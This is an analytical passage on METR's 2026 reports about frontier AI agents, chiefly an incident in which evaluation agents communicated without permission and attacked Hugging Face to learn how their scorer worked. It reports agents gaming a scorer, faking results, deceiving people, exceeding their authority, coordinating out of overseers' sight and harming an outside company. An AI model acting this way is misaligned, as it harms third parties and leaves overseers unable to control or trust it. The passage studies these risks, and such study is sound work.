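METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied how agents behave outside situations designed to test their desire for power. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small group of agents running without permission, but could not have made that group very hard to shut down. The evidence is not a complete record, because the companies could withdraw without public notice and METR let them remove confidential information.

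METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises this work, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations and benchmarks of models' tendencies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These incidents, like Anthropic's examples, show what agents can do but not how often they do it.

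The most serious known incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), a summary by one of the investigators, also gives this as the agents' most common stated reason. Less common reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials.

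This unauthorised action served a narrow task and fits the pursuit claim better than anything in the staged tests. Agents with different tasks sought the same means, information and access to other computers, and harmed an outside company in pursuing them. METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their work and still took part. The attack occurred during a test, although Pinker had expected engineers to prevent such behaviour by testing systems and building in safeguards.

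Still, the agents' goals were less varied than the pursuit claim requires, because they were all trying to get a pass from what they took to be the same scorer. Their decisions were not independent either. Over 90% of the agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack joined it, often because they were inclined to help their peers. Participants were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents the evaluation had launched, but many of the rest may have had solvable tasks or never discovered that they could communicate. These figures don't establish a rate for AI agents in general.

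The incident is also mixed evidence on self-preservation. METR found that some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to give the others information. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it already expected to fail. Bostrom had expected something similar of software agents, because the survival of any one copy may matter little to them if others can carry on the work.

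The attack shows that a present-day agent will attack outsiders for the sake of a test score, and it is evidence for the pursuit claim for capable agents that cannot finish a task by legitimate means. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". It is weaker evidence for catastrophic pursuit. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and permanent control over humanity would have done little to help them get it.
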